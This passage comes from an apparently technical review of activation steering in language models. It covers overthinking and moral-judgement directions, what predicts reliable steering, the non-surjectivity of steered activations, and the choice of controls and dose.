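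The probe also failed to indicate which questions steering would help. Across individual questions, the correlation between its confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002, though the effect on a single question is a coarse measure because each answer is only right or wrong.

Liu has good evidence against the simple explanation that the steering did nothing. In three conditions that Liu examined in full, between 38 and 56 percent of the answers changed. The same code made the model refuse more often when Liu used a refusal direction. At a typical setting, the steps were about 17 percent of the activation's length, far larger than the step that switched JSON formatting in Gemma.

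Removing the overthinking direction at layer 16 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 across ten directions. Ten random directions are too few to estimate a small p-value well, but a separate test on the individual questions gave p = 0.01. The output therefore seems to depend on this direction. Either the direction mixes a sign of failure with information the model needs to answer, or it is part of correct reasoning, and Liu's data fit both explanations.

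The overlap with correctness supports the idea of mixing. By Liu's measure, 88 percent of the signal lay along a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in general, yet steering along that shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

Timing may be part of the reason. The probe read the activation at the end of the answer. At the end of the question, the same kind of probe was only 54.4 percent accurate, where chance is 50. If the signal mostly appears as the reasoning goes wrong, it can help flag a bad answer but comes too late to prevent one. When Liu discarded the 40 percent of answers with the lowest scores from a related correctness probe, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

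The negative result applies to fixed directions. A small neural network trained to modify the activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Its modification depends on the activation it receives, so it may partly avoid disturbing the information needed for the answer.

### Moral judgements

In the moral-judgement study, a direction almost unrelated to the correct verdict had a large effect on the model's verdict. Shi trained one probe to distinguish questions about rules from questions about consequences (the framing), and another to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable actions according to the datasets' labels. In Qwen2.5-7B, projections on the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict label. For the verdict direction, the correlations were 0.02 and 0.86.

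On questions about acceptable actions, a step along the framing direction shifted the log-odds of "acceptable" about twice as much as a step of the same size against the verdict direction, although these correlations suggest steering with the verdict direction. A step of 60 along the framing direction raised the log-odds by 2.24, which multiplies the odds by more than nine. The same step against the verdict direction lowered the log-odds by 1.11.

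Part of any such effect could come from disturbing the model. At a strength of 40, the framing direction produced an average shift of 1.72 either way, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random directions. Its effect was more than twice as large, but the random effect is far from negligible, and two random directions are too few to give a good idea of its range.

Ablating either direction at layer 10 had almost no selective effect. Shi concludes that the directions are sufficient to shift the judgement but not necessary, probably because the model represents the information in several places. The projection on the framing direction also had no clear correlation with the model's style of reasoning on neutral prompts (r = −0.056, p = 0.79). These values imply a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the test could have missed even a moderate correlation.

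The shift in log-odds did not always change the answer. On ten consequence-framed questions from scenarios where the two framings call for opposite verdicts, steering moved the log-odds by 2.61 on average, but the model gave the same verdict every time. A study that recorded only the answers would have found no effect on these questions.

### Why some behaviours are hard to steer

Steering can raise the log-odds of a behaviour on average and still lower them on many prompts. If the change in log-odds is normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, steering lowers the log-odds on 31 percent of prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured this share for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. For each behaviour, the paper computed a difference in means at layer 13 from 250 pairs of texts and tested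 it on 500 other prompts. The output measure was the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer.

One of two properties of the training activations that predicted successful steering was how closely the differences within pairs agreed in direction. Braun subtracted the activations within each pair and computed the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference. Behaviours with higher similarities had larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect. If the differences point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well.

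The other predictor is how well the direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun measures this by d′, which equals √(2J), where J is the Fisher ratio that Shi uses to choose a layer. Effects were also larger and more reliable when d′ was higher.

This seems to contradict the results on invented entities, where separation was perfect but control was poor. The difference probably lies in what the two groups represent. Braun read the activations at an answer token that either matched the behaviour or did not, and then measured the choice between such answers, so the groups differed in the behaviour that steering was supposed to change. In the entity experiments, the groups differed in whether the question was about an invented or a real entity, which is separate from whether the model refuses. Good separation is therefore a better sign that steering will work when the labels describe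 the output than when they describe the input.

The behaviours in this study were all choices between two answers in one model, and the link between separation and steering is a correlation across behaviours. Braun also tried seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting directions clearly differed but had similar effects overall, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one version tended to be hard to steer with the others. Better prompts alone are therefore unlikely to make those behaviours easy to steer.

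### Are steered activations too unnatural to be informative?

Steering might reveal only how a model reacts to states that no prompt could produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a version of this in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. There are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many points in a continuous activation space. Under fairly mild assumptions about the model, adding a steering vector almost surely leads to a point that matches no prompt. This also holds for steering vectors computed as differences in means. Even if a vector is designed to match another prompt's activation at one token, the two runs almost surely diverge at the next.

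The proof is convincing, but its criterion, an exact match with an activation that some prompt produces, is extremely strict. Changing one entry of an activation by a billionth would also produce an activation that matches no prompt, with no noticeable effect on the output. Two different activations can also lead to the same answer. Mishra and colleagues are right to warn that successful steering does not show that a prompt could produce the same behaviour. Whether steering identifies a cause depends more on how far the steered activation lies from natural ones and whether the later layers respond to it in the usual way.

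Shi checked how far each coordinate was from its usual mean. At the largest strength, 94.2 percent of the coordinates stayed within three standard deviations. In a normal distribution 99.7 percent would, so about 20 times as many coordinates as expected lay outside that range. Checking coordinates one at a time would also miss unusual combinations of values that are each typical on their own.

A better reply is to keep the activation close to those of real prompts. Wurgaft and colleagues did this for concepts such as days of the week by steering along a curve fitted through the average activations. The probability then moved from one day to the next in order. When they steered in a straight line between two days, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more probable than any day. They also searched for activations that would produce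 the orderly sequence of probabilities, and found that these lay close to the same curve. Their results support the view that activations affect the output in a regular way, but also show that straight-line steering can misrepresent this relationship.

### Dose, side effects and controls

Steering strengths, like raw projections, are hard to compare between models. For their entity experiments, Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma, 5 in Qwen and 1 in Llama. Dividing by the activation's length helps, but the standard deviation of the projection across ordinary prompts is a more useful unit. If that standard deviation is 2, a step of 20 is ten standard deviations, and a result at that strength is weak evidence about differences between ordinary prompts. Testing steps of one or two standard deviations would answer the objection directly. If the effect changed smoothly from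 small to large steps, the results at large steps would also be more credible.

Too strong a step can also damage the text. At high strengths, Gemma repeated "Paris" over and over. Log-odds between two tokens can hide such damage, because they may rise even as both tokens become very improbable. Reporting the total probability of the two answers would reveal this, and testing unrelated questions at the same strength would show what else the step affects. For example, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* measured refusals of harmless requests as well as the intended refusals. Without this comparison, the steering would have looked like a complete success.

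Random directions of the same length are the usual control for general disturbance, and some results, such as the JSON switch, pass it easily. But random directions are a weak control when only a few dimensions affect the output. If the output responds mainly to 40 of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only about 1 percent of its squared length in those 40. Almost any direction computed from real texts could have more. Directions for unrelated concepts, computed by the same method, are therefore a stricter control. In a small test of this kind by Galeone and colleagues, ten directions between irrelevant pairs of tokens also left the formatting unchanged.

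Ablation has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a component that the model uses. Vaidvanathan and colleagues discuss attention heads in GPT-2 small that appear unimportant when tested alone but take over when other heads with the same function are missing. Components can also interact strongly. On one task, ablating all 144 heads lowered the output measure by less than ablating only the 26 heads thought to perform the task. A null result such as Shi's is therefore weak evidence that a direction plays no part. The natural next step is to ablate several candidates together, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

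### What can move an output and what normally does

Even a clean steering result does not establish how much the direction contributes in ordinary use. In the mediation example, suppose the user's added sentence raised the projection by 2, and each unit of projection raised the log-odds by 0.5. The projection then accounts for 1 of the 5 units by which the sentence raised the log-odds. If the slope stayed constant, a steering step of 10 would raise the log-odds by 5, as much as the sentence did. An experimenter might conclude that the direction explains the model's agreement, although it normally carries only a fifth of the effect.

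Steering also has strong effects on task preferences and weaker ones on evaluation awareness. These effects show that the directions can affect what the model chooses or writes, but not how much of the normal variation between prompts the directions mediate.

One argument for steering is that a direction is probably relevant to a behaviour if small steps along it control that behaviour reliably and with few side effects. This is reasonable for JSON formatting, where the direction lies close to the output and a step of 0.6 percent of the activation's length was enough. It is less convincing for refusal, where 11 different directions had nearly the same effect, or for moral judgements, where ablation changed little.

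Patching the projection between naturally occurring prompts is the most direct way to test whether a direction affects the output probabilities, because it changes the projection by amounts that prompts actually produce. Patching each prompt's projection into the other would reveal any interaction with the rest of the prompt, and repeating the test with directions for unrelated concepts would show how much of the effect is specific. This test would strengthen the steering studies of personas, refusal, medical answers and moral judgements, and it requires little more than the activations and log-odds that many of these experiments already record.
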